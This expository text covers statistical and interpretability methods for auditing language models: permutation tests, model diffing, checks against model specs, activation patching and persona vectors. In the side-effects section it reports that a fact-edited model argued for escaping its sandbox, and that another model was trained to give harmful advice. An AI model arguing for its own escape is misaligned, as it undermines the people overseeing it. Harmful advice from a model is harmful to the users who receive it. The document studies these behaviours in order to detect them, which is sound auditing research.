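An elicitation rate measures one model on a behaviour that the auditor chose in advance, but auditors often want to compare two models without a particular behaviour in mind. For example, a company may have released a new version of its model, or a customer may suspect that a provider has replaced the advertised model with a cheaper one. A statistical test can show whether the two models' outputs differ at all. Finding out how they differ takes more work, because someone has to describe the difference in words and then check the description.

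### The permutation test

Suppose an auditor sends the same question to two models, five times each, and all five of model A's answers are longer than all five of model B's. If the models were identical, each of the 252 ways to divide the ten answers between them, five each, would be equally likely. Only two of these ways keep the five longest answers together, one assigning them to model A and the other to model B. Identical models would therefore produce such a clean split with probability 2/252, or about 0.8%. This procedure is called a permutation test, and the 0.8% is its p-value.

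Larger samples have too many divisions to check, so a computer tries B random ones. If c of them give a difference at least as large as the actual one, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

The added 1 counts the actual division, so p can never be zero.

Comparing only the lengths of two answers misses most of the ways they can differ. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compare meanings. They use another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compute how similar the lists are for each pair of answers. One set of similarities comes from pairs within model A's answers, and the other from pairs with one answer from each model. If the models behave alike, the two sets should have similar distributions. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,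 which is zero when two distributions match. They then shuffle the answers between the models and recalculate the divergence. Shuffling the similarities directly would be a mistake, because one odd answer affects many of them.

Gao and colleagues had already applied a test of this kind to commercial services in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). A customer who pays for a particular open model can't see what the provider is actually running, but can compare the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which requires a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two answers are:

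MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the provider, and E is an average. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each source and 0.6 between them, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4. If the sources are the same, MMD² is zero.

The kernel determines which differences the test can find. A kernel that scores 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others can in principle detect any difference, but two long answers are almost never identical, so the test would need a very large sample. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers match. They expect this to work better with small samples, though it can miss some differences.

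Exact matching works well when the outputs are choices from a short list. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to check which model an agent runs on, by comparing how often the agent chooses each of its tools. If one model picks a search tool 70% of the time and a calculator 30%, and another picks them 60% and 40% of the time, the test statistic is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. For each prompt, the auditor generates about 100 answers with the trusted copy, scores these and the provider's answer with the copy's token probabilities, and finds where the provider's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the ranks from many prompts will be evenly spread.

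### What a p-value leaves out

The chance that two models are the same depends partly on how likely a change was before the test, so a p-value of 0.8% does not mean that chance is 0.8%. The p-value also does not measure the size of the difference. Suppose model A ends 16 of 20 answers with an offer of further help, and model B ends 10 of 20 that way. The difference is 30 percentage points, but a permutation test gives a p-value of about 0.10. If the rates are instead 51% and 50% in samples of 100,000 answers each, the p-value is below 0.00001. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the auditor should report the size of the difference alongside the p-value.

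Some measures of the size of a difference are hard to interpret, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Rauba and colleagues use. When they told GPT-4 to answer a health question in one of four medical roles, the divergence from its ordinary answers was between 0.20 and 0.25, and none of the changes was significant. Telling it to answer as a comedian produced a highly significant divergence of 0.32. A value of 0.20 therefore seems to be about what random variation produces in samples of this size. A difference in how often a stated feature appears is much easier to understand.

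A large p-value is also poor evidence that two models are the same. Rauba and colleagues compared GPT-4 with several other models on a fixed prompt, and only SmolLM and Llama 3.1 differed significantly from it. The others surely don't answer exactly as GPT-4 does, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could usually identify a chat model from a single answer. The sample was probably too small, or the measure of meaning didn't capture the differences. Rauba and colleagues treat a large p-value only as a failure to detect a shift in meaning with the chosen measure.

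### Putting a difference into words

Even after a significant result, the auditor does not know what changed. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use language models both to propose differences and to check them.

An auditor can sort prompts into groups by topic and collect answers to each prompt from both models. A language model called the Hypothesizer reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and writes a short description of how the models differ. Another, the Discriminator, receives this description and one answer to a prompt not given to the Hypothesizer. Without being told which model wrote the answer, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the first model.

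Fresh prompts are essential because any 20 pairs contain coincidences. If model A mentions dogs in four of its answers and model B in none, the Hypothesizer may report that A tends to mention dogs. That description would fit those answers but fail on new ones.

Pope and colleagues summarise the scores with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random answer from the first model scores higher than a random answer from the second, with ties counting as half. A useless description has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. With N scored answers, half from each model, the standard error of a useless description's AUC is about 1/√(3N). That is 0.065 for 80 answers and 0.029 for 400, so larger tests can confirm weaker differences.

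### Testing 200 differences at once

A Hypothesizer can write hundreds of descriptions, and some will pass a statistical test by chance. Suppose it proposes 200 differences between two identical models, and the auditor tests each one at the 5% level. About 10 will pass, and the audit report could then include them even though the differences don't exist. If the tests are independent, the chance that none will pass is 0.95^200, which is less than 1 in 10,000.

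The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%, but it also rejects many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Pope and colleagues use, is less strict. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

p_(i) ≤ (i / m) × 0.05

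The auditor then accepts that difference and all those with smaller p-values. Suppose the 200 sorted p-values include these:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 |
| 25 | 0.0050 | 0.00625 |
| 26 | 0.0090 | 0.0065 |
| 40 | 0.0450 | 0.0100 |
| 41 | 0.0600 | 0.01025 |

If every p-value after rank 25 is above its threshold, Benjamini–Hochberg accepts 25 differences. Testing without a correction would accept 40, and Bonferroni would accept only 4. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of the differences Benjamini–Hochberg accepts will be false on average, or about one in a list of 25. That error rate is usually acceptable for a list of leads to investigate further. Either correction works only if the auditor counts every difference tested, including those that looked unpromising and were left out of the report.

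The same problem affects the experiments in which Rauba and colleagues gave models different roles. They tested eight roles on nine models, and 18 of the 72 comparisons were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about four, so some of the effects are probably real. But Rauba and colleagues don't appear to have applied the Bonferroni correction here, though they recommend it, and at most two of the 18 would remain significant if they had.

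### Side effects of changing a model

Pope and colleagues tested their method on known differences by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the same model instructed to adopt a persona, such as a believer in Hinduism. They ran the comparison four times for each of 36 personas, using prompts about the other 35. In every run at least one description named the persona, though this is a lenient standard. An average of 65% of the prompt groups produced a description that named the persona, while almost 99% produced one that passed the statistical test. So in about a third of the groups, the description helped to tell the models apart without naming what had changed.

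They next examined three real changes to Llama models: training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, editing ten facts directly in the network, and trying to remove knowledge of Harry Potter. The table gives the number of differences that passed the test, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Statements about traits and views (135 tested) | Sentences to complete (50 tested) | Factual questions (15 tested) |
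|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

The model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning worked through problems step by step, as expected. It also described itself more often as an AI without goals of its own and expressed more support for human oversight. Pope and colleagues suggest that these changes came from DeepSeek's training on human feedback. However, the original Llama seems to have had no post-training as an assistant, so training it on almost any set of assistant answers might have had a similar effect.

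Editing facts had stranger side effects. One edit made the model say that Abel Seyler had died in Tirana, Albania, and another placed someone else in Tajikistan. The edited model brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers, and described film actors as political exiles and prisoners. It also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales, perhaps because the edits used a question format. A standard test that recorded only the probability of "yes" or "no" had found almost no change, with an average shift of about 0.015.

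After Harry Potter was removed, the model more often left sentences blank or completed them with vague or false claims. None of the descriptions that passed mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was weak, with a highest AUC of 0.644.

Pope and colleagues point to the zero in the table as evidence that their method doesn't produce false differences. The result is reassuring because 135 uncorrected tests at the 5% level would yield about seven false findings if no difference were real. But the two models were not identical, so the method could also have missed real differences that were too small to detect. A more direct check would compare two batches of answers from the same model, because any difference it found would be false.

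The number of findings also depends on the Discriminator. For the edited model, an average of 29.3 differences per set of prompts passed when the Discriminator was a Qwen model, 16.7 when it was GPT-5-nano, and 14 when it was Gemini. With all three Discriminators, training on DeepSeek's reasoning came out as the largest change and removing Harry Potter as the smallest, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact counts.

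A description can pass even if parts of it are wrong, as Pope and colleagues accept. Suppose it says that model A's answers are longer, more cautious and less accurate. If A's answers are only longer, the Discriminator may still do well by using length. When Pope and colleagues shortened a long description of how two models responded to narcissistic statements, its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75, so some of its success had come from the details they cut. An auditor who wants to report that A is more cautious should test that claim separately.

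### Two ways to propose differences

A language model that reads answers can miss patterns spread thinly across thousands of them. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, look for differences by counting features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, which people then try to interpret. Jiang and colleagues feed all the answers to Llama 3.3 70B and count the features in its activity. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on closed models. The autoencoder has 65,536 features, with labels such as "mentions of dogs". The features whose frequency differs most between two sets of answers become candidate differences. In one comparison, Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other frontier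 models.

Jiang and colleagues reported that this approach found bigger differences than a language model reading pairs of answers, at a half to an eighth of the cost. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared the approach with an improved version of the language-model method. In this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the answers in each pair, and a program groups similar differences. Gemini then summarises each group in a sentence. The program discards any group in which fewer than 65% of the entries point to the same model.

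Both methods proposed differences from answers to 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat, and an LLM judge checked them on 500 others. Kempf and colleagues measured frequency, the share of the 500 pairs in which the judge saw the behaviour, and accuracy, the share of those pairs in which the predicted model showed it more strongly. Jiang and colleagues had used a single score, roughly equivalent to

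score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1. So does one that appears in every pair but matches the prediction only 55% of the time. An auditor looking for rare dangerous behaviour would much prefer the first, so it is more useful to report frequency and accuracy separately.

Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate how interesting and abstract each description was, and recorded how many descriptions the judge accepted on the original 1,000 prompts. The two methods were about equal in accuracy, frequency and interest. The language model's descriptions were more abstract, and the judge usually accepted more of them. For example, both methods found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The language model described tables as a way of organising information,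 while the autoencoder method's description referred to the vertical bars and hyphens that draw them. A direct count confirmed the difference, with tables in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's.

The other two comparisons involved models with known training. Both methods found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice also gave harmful advice on these general prompts. The language model's description of this applied to only 17 pairs (3.4%), but it was right in all of them. Only the language model detected that the trained Qwen's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496. Neither method detected that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user was a woman.

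These results weaken the case for preferring autoencoders in general, but they don't settle which method costs less. Jiang and colleagues' method saves the most when an auditor compares many models, because the features of each answer can be reused. For a single pair, a language model is simpler and its descriptions are easier to use. An autoencoder is a sensible addition if small differences in wording or formatting matter.

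Both approaches compare what the models write. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) instead compare the probabilities that two models assign to words in existing text. They found, for instance, that larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling. The method can reveal differences between models with nearly the same average performance, but a model that predicts archaic spelling well won't necessarily use it when answering a question.

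### From a difference to a disposition

A finding such as "model A hedges more than model B" may pass all these tests and still hold only for the prompts in the sample. It supports a claim about a disposition only if it also predicts how the models behave on new kinds of prompt.

Pope and colleagues tested each description on other groups of prompts. The description that the edited model turns entertainers into political figures had an AUC of 0.88 on the group that produced it and 0.56 on the others. The description of how the model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning handled narcissistic statements had an AUC of 0.90 on its own group and 0.87 on the others, so it seems to describe a much broader change. But all the groups came from the same collection of prompts, which asked the model whether it would say a given statement. These results therefore don't show that the difference would appear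 in a long conversation or in another language.

A description's failure on other prompts can also mislead, because some of those prompts give the behaviour no chance to appear. On statements about escaping a sandbox (a restricted environment for running software), the edited model more often treated the restriction as imprisonment and argued for escape. This description had an AUC of 0.58 on those statements and 0.49 elsewhere, but prompts about subjects such as art or religion give a model little opportunity to show its views on sandboxes.

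The Gemma model shows how much the choice of prompts matters. The trained model treated its user as a woman when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to reveal this. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both the trained and the original Gemma. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A few dozen questions about clothes might have revealed a difference, but more samples from the same prompts would not have helped much.

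To test the claim about escape, an auditor could write new prompts in which an agent lacks a permission it needs, faces a shutdown or learns that someone is monitoring it. Before running them, the auditor should predict how much more often the edited model will argue for its freedom than the original will.

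## Does a model follow rules, or does its output only fit them?

If the model with ten edited facts produces arguments for its own freedom in every new situation the auditor devises, the auditor can claim that it has a disposition, but not yet that it follows a rule. The model may be responding to words such as "sandbox" rather than to the restriction itself. As with Wittgenstein's pupil, more outputs of the same kind won't show which.

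### Separating a rule from its rivals

A shop's system prompt might contain the instruction "If the customer wants a refund, send the conversation to billing; otherwise, send it to support." An assistant that sends 100 refund requests to billing may be following this instruction, reacting to the word "refund", or sending everything to billing.

The auditor can exclude the last possibility by changing only the condition. "I'd like a refund for my kettle" and "I'd like a manual for my kettle" differ in one word, and only the first should go to billing. The auditor can then use new cases to distinguish the other two possibilities. "Can I have my money back?" should go to billing even though it doesn't contain the word "refund", and "I don't want a refund, just a working kettle" should go to support even though it contains that word.

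An assistant that sorts all these messages correctly could still be using some other cue that nobody varied. Researchers with access to the network can look for internal activity that tracks whether the customer wants a refund, then change that activity while keeping the message the same. If the assistant then routes the message differently, that activity helps cause the decision.

### Letter pairs as material and as language

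Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested whether models respond to what an instruction means or only to the words and letters in it. They compared three kinds of prompt. The first asked for an ordinary English story of about 20 sentences. The second also asked for an ordinary English story, but listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". The third listed the same pairs, described them as the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story in that language. No prompt included an example of the output.

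Text in a prompt tends to recur in the answer. If this explained the models' use of the rare letter pairs, the two prompts that listed them should have had similar effects. The researchers collected 50 answers per model for each kind of prompt and measured what share of the letter pairs in each answer came from the list. The table gives the medians.

| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, ordinary story | Pairs as a language |
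|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3, no post-training | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Exposure to the pairs had some effect, but in four of the five cases the instruction to use them had a much larger effect. The figure for Qwen3 with reasoning is low because its output includes reasoning in English. Without that text, its rate was 62.9% when the pairs formed a language and 2.1% when the prompt only listed them. For GPT-4o, all 50 answers in the invented language had a higher rate than every answer to the prompt that only listed the pairs. Llama did not pass, because its answers in the invented language had the higher rate in only 57% of comparisons (counting ties as half), which is not significantly different from chance.

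Exposure alone is therefore a poor explanation for the four successes. However, Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts differed in more than the role of the letter pairs, since one asked for English and the other for a new language. A stricter test would use two prompts that are identical except that one says "use these pairs" and the other says "ignore these pairs".

Another of their experiments comes closer to changing only one condition. Models had to add an irrelevant verb after each main verb and mark it with "-qw". A second version of the prompt also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. The paired verbs became less similar in all five cases, including Llama, but the models also marked fewer verbs correctly.

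The hardest tasks required translation between two invented languages. In one language, "-qw" marked the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the other, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copied "-qw" would turn a past event into a future one. All the models' answers were closer to the correct translation than random strings were, but copying letters from the prompt would probably achieve this too. Exact matches are better evidence, and Qwen3 with reasoning produced a few.

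In another translation task, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the researchers found only one of 19 strings from the prompts and answers in eight large collections of training text, and it appeared in unrelated contexts.

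Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that how often words and letters occur together can't fully explain what language models write. Their results support this, but they come from outputs alone, so they don't show how a model applies a rule or why it fails to.

### Swapping activity between prompts

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, looked inside three small open models: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B. Each prompt gave the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight examples and a new number. A model could work out whether the condition holds and then choose the word, or it could go from the number to the word in a single step, and the correct answer would be the same either way.

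A language model processes text through a series of layers (34 in Gemma 3 4B), each passing its activity to the next. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the activity at one layer from the first run into the second, and see whether the second answer changes. Thavarasa and Sukumar copied the activity at the last token of the prompt.

Changing only the number from 7 to 3 would have made the condition false and also changed the correct answer to "cat", so a successful patch would not have revealed whether the layer carried the condition's truth value or the answer. They therefore also used a swapped rule, "if the number is greater than 5, output cat, otherwise output dog". The table shows what should happen when the receiving prompt has the original rule and the number 7, so that its own answer is "dog".

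| Activity copied from | Condition there | Answer there | New answer if the layer carries the condition | New answer if the layer carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, number 3 | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 7 | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | False | dog | cat | dog |

The two prompts with the swapped rule lead to opposite predictions. In the English version of the test on Gemma 3 4B, patches at layers 20 to 22 followed the condition. Copying from the swapped rule with a true condition never changed the answer, while copying from it with a false condition changed the answer 97% to 100% of the time. The pattern reversed at layer 23, where copying from the true-condition prompt changed the answer 99% of the time and copying from the false-condition prompt never did. The model seems to test the condition first and select the word at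 a later stage.

Further patches traced the condition back to the number in the prompt. Changing the activity at that position had its strongest effect at layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20, so the information about the condition had moved to the end of the prompt by then. Copying activity from an unrelated prompt with the same answer changed the answer only about 4% of the time, so the main result is not a side effect of disturbing the network.

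The researchers repeated the test in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. They translated the rule and the examples but kept the numerals and the words "dog" and "cat". Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 met a standard set in advance. The exception, Qwen3 8B in Tamil, narrowly missed it at the layer their procedure selected and met it at another. The boundary between the stages was not always as sharp as in Gemma 3 4B. In Qwen3 8B, the signal for the condition peaked at layer 23, and the signal for the word became dominant only at layer 30.

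In Gemma 3 4B, the condition stage also appeared when the answers were "block" and "allow", when each answer was two tokens long, and when the rule had three possible outputs. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of condition, such as whether a letter is a vowel, because the researchers changed only the item being tested, which changes the condition and the answer together.

### What carried over to other words and languages

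To study the later stage, Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a program to find a direction in the network's activity that would switch "dog" and "cat". It switched the words for nearly every new number. If the direction represented a general instruction to take the other branch, it should also have switched "fox" and "owl" under the same rule, but it did so in at most 1.3% of cases in any of the three models.

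In Gemma 3 4B, the only model tested this way, the direction learned from English prompts carried over to Tamil and Chinese, where it switched "dog" and "cat" at least 97% of the time. The answer words were still in English, which makes the transfer less surprising. The direction seems to be tied to those words, whatever the language of the rule.

Training on two pairs at once did not produce a general switch either. A direction trained on dog/cat and block/allow worked perfectly on both pairs, but at most 1% of the time on fox/owl. It worked up to 46% of the time on flag/approve, which resembles block/allow. A general switch might still exist in a part of the network the researchers didn't search, or in a form their method couldn't detect.

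The difference matters when monitoring a rule such as "if the order exceeds the limit, flag it; otherwise approve it". A monitor that reads the condition may still work if the developer changes "flag" to "hold", but an intervention on the choice of word would probably need retraining.

### Why this is better evidence than a correct answer

A correct answer shows that the model's output fits the rule in one case. When the patching experiments kept the prompt the same but changed an internal signal that tracked the condition, the answer changed as the rule predicts. This comes close to directly demonstrating that the model detects the condition and responds because of it.

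The signal in the middle layers might be the number 3 instead of the judgement "false", with a later layer comparing the 3 with the threshold. A decisive test would copy the activity for the number 4 from a prompt with a threshold of 3, where the condition is true, into a prompt with a threshold of 5. The model should then act as though the condition were true if the layer carries the judgement, and false if it carries the number. Thavarasa and Sukumar did not run this test, but a learned direction for "true" and "false" accounted for 67% of the effect of a full patch, which favours the judgement. It is also unclear whether the model took the condition from the written rule or inferred it from the eight examples.

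The experiment used three small models and an artificial rule stated in the prompt. When a habit comes from training instead, such as mentioning a goblin if the user seems playful, the prompt doesn't state the condition, so the auditor has to guess it before looking for a signal that tracks it.

### Checking a model against published rules

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow, the best-known examples being OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Developers use such documents in both training and evaluation. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* argues that publication helps the public only if there is evidence that models comply, since people might otherwise trust a model that doesn't follow its own specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests and describes the Model Spec as a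 target that the company is still adjusting its systems to meet.

In this kind of audit, researchers split a developer's document into separate rules, write prompts that should trigger each one, and have a language model judge the answers. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a minimum standard that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's rules when judged by the developer's own model. Failing this standard is hard to excuse, but passing it is weaker evidence because the two models may share a blind spot. In *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) extracted 205 testable rules from Anthropic's document and 197 from OpenAI's, then tested them in multi-turn conversations designed to put the model under pressure.

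These methods take the rules as given. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) instead looked for problems in the rules by finding requests on which models disagree. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user needs a paragraph for a board meeting stating, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve costs. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one of the values. This produced over 410,000 requests, of which about 300,000 were sufficiently distinct.

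Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request and value, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and each model's answer got the score of the description it matched. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure. If six models scored 2 and six scored 5, the standard deviation would be 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. On over 220,000 requests, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and on over 70,000, most of the models diverged. The requests were written to cause conflict, so these counts don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use.

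### What disagreement between models shows

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged every answer using the full document, and the majority verdict counted. An answer failed if it broke a rule or if its compliance was unclear. The table covers 1,000 requests from each group.

| Result for the five models | Random requests | High disagreement, all 12 models | High disagreement, OpenAI models |
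|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that disagreement strongly predicts problems in the specification. They rely mainly on the last row, because five quite different answers that all fail suggest that no answer could pass. But all five answers failed for only about one in 20 of the requests that divided the OpenAI models. For 77%, some models passed and others failed, which we would also expect if the rule were clear and some models broke it. Disagreement helps find requests worth reading, but doesn't by itself show that the specification is flawed.

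The cases they read suggest several faults in the rules. For some requests for sensitive information, a principle of assuming good intentions conflicted with safety restrictions, so both helping and refusing seemed to break a rule. In another case, a user in a dangerous area wanted to build a weapon for self-defence. Every model refused, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. All the answers passed, so the rules did not distinguish a refusal that offered help from one that offered no alternative.

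Other rules were too vague for the judges to apply consistently. One user asked for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. The document did not specify whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

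Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed 72% of the time on average. Judges who flagged answers at random, at the same overall rate of 40%, would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42. The rule for combining the judges' verdicts can matter more than the choice of model. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough.

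### Looking for contradictions in the text

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) points out that disagreement between models can be a misleading test of whether a specification contradicts itself. Models may disagree because of their training or abilities even if the rule is clear, and they may all resolve a contradiction in the same way, which would hide it. Outsiders also don't know which version of the specification a given model was trained on.

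They therefore examined the August 2026 version of the Model Spec itself. They divided it into 405 rules, each with a condition, a required behaviour and a level of authority. The document already gives precedence to the higher-level rule in a conflict, so they compared only rules at the same level. Two such rules are inconsistent if, in some possible situation, both conditions hold and no response satisfies both requirements. Claude Opus 5 had to describe such a situation and explain why no exception or example elsewhere in the document resolved the conflict.

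This produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers accepted five of them. Without the requirement for supporting evidence, the same model reported 221 candidates, of which only three held up. An auditor who simply asks a model to find contradictions will therefore get mostly false alarms.

In one accepted case, a user supplies code with a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and reply only with code. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for, and another is that code should typically run. In another case, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for a program to read. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

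The five contradictions are not equally convincing. In the first, the word "typically" arguably leaves room for an exception. In another, a mother who has put a child at risk wants to hear that she isn't a bad mother. One rule permits polite reassurance and the other forbids flattery, so a model can follow both by withholding the reassurance. OpenAI responded positively to the report and began internal discussions. Five is a minimum, because nobody knows how many contradictions the search missed.

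### Telling a broken rule from a vague one

A ban on em dashes is a clear rule, and GPT-4.1 broke it when it kept about a third of them. A rule about being objective is less clear, so a failed test may reflect how the judge interprets "objective" as much as how the model behaves.

Auditors can report rule violations separately from disagreements between judges. Suppose three language models judge 200 answers against a rule. They agree that 135 comply and 15 don't, and they split on the other 50. The model broke the rule in 10% of the cases where the judges agreed, and a quarter of the answers could not be assessed. A single overall violation rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 32.5%, depending on how the auditor counted the 50. People should also check some of the unanimous cases, since all three judges can misread an answer or the rule in the same way. If the judges split on most answers,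 the developer needs to rewrite the rule before anyone can audit it.

A model can comply perfectly with a clear rule without following it. For example, a model that never comments on translations would satisfy the rule against commenting on those meant for programs. The auditor should have the model translate the same false sentence twice, once for a program and once for a person, and check that it comments only in the second case. Outside auditors can run this test on any model, but they can't patch the internal activations of a closed one, so evidence about whether it detects the condition internally has to come from the developer.

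## Can a disposition be located inside the model?

Thavarasa and Sukumar had a written rule to guide their search inside the network, but an auditor looking for the mechanism behind sycophancy has none, since sycophancy comes from training. Finding this mechanism would still strengthen an audit, because it would supply the causal basis that Lewis's account of dispositions requires. Researchers usually look for it as a direction in the model's activations.

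### Activity as a list of numbers

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized open model, has 48 layers, and each activation has 5,120 numbers. A direction gives each number a weight. The weighted sum, called the projection, measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers and a direction had weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The activation (4, 2) would have a projection of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The activation (0, 5) is quite different but would also have a projection of 4. A projection therefore keeps only a small part of the information in an activation.

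### How to build a persona vector

In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and uses it to study how traits develop during training.

The researchers write instructions that evoke a trait and opposite instructions that suppress it. The model answers 20 questions under five phrasings of each kind of instruction, and an LLM judge discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. The researchers then average the activations at one layer over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for each kind of instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages.

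In the two-number example, suppose the average is (5, 3) for sycophantic answers and (2, −1) for the opposite kind. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by the length gives the weights 0.6 and 0.8. The projection is 5.4 for the sycophantic average and 0.4 for the other. To monitor a new answer, the researchers compute its projection. If its activation is (4, 2), the projection is 4, which is closer to 5.4 than to 0.4, so the answer is closer to the sycophantic average.

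They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations as it writes. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to (4, 2) gives (5.2, 3.6) and raises the projection from 4 to 6. Subtracting 4 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.6, −1.2) and lowers it to zero, which removes the direction from that activation. For real models, Moskvoretskii and colleagues write steering as

h ← h + c μ v / ‖v‖

where h is the activation, v is the persona vector and μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer. A strength of c = 0.2 therefore adds a vector a fifth as long as a typical activation.

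The vectors were tested on 20 questions that were not used to build them. In OLMo 3, a model whose developers published copies saved during training, usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of the initial training on text. Vectors from these early copies also steered the finished assistant. Post-training therefore seems to adjust traits the network could already express, at least for evil, sycophancy and rudeness. The vector for humour barely worked even at the end of the initial training.

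The method works better for some traits than for others. If the differences between individual pairs of answers point in many directions, their average represents none of them well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the agreement between these differences predicts how well steering will work. Failing to find a vector is only weak evidence that a trait is absent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a vector the standard method could not extract from a model was recoverable from a related fine-tuned version.

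### What the vectors predict, and what steering costs

If a direction corresponds to a disposition, projections onto it should predict behaviour on unfamiliar material. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) concludes that monitoring with steering vectors may work on data similar to that used to build them but is unreliable elsewhere. This seriously limits their use as evidence of a disposition. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about directions for the Big Five traits. These were useful for detecting a trait, but their steering effect depended heavily on context, and an explicit description of a personality in the prompt overrode them.

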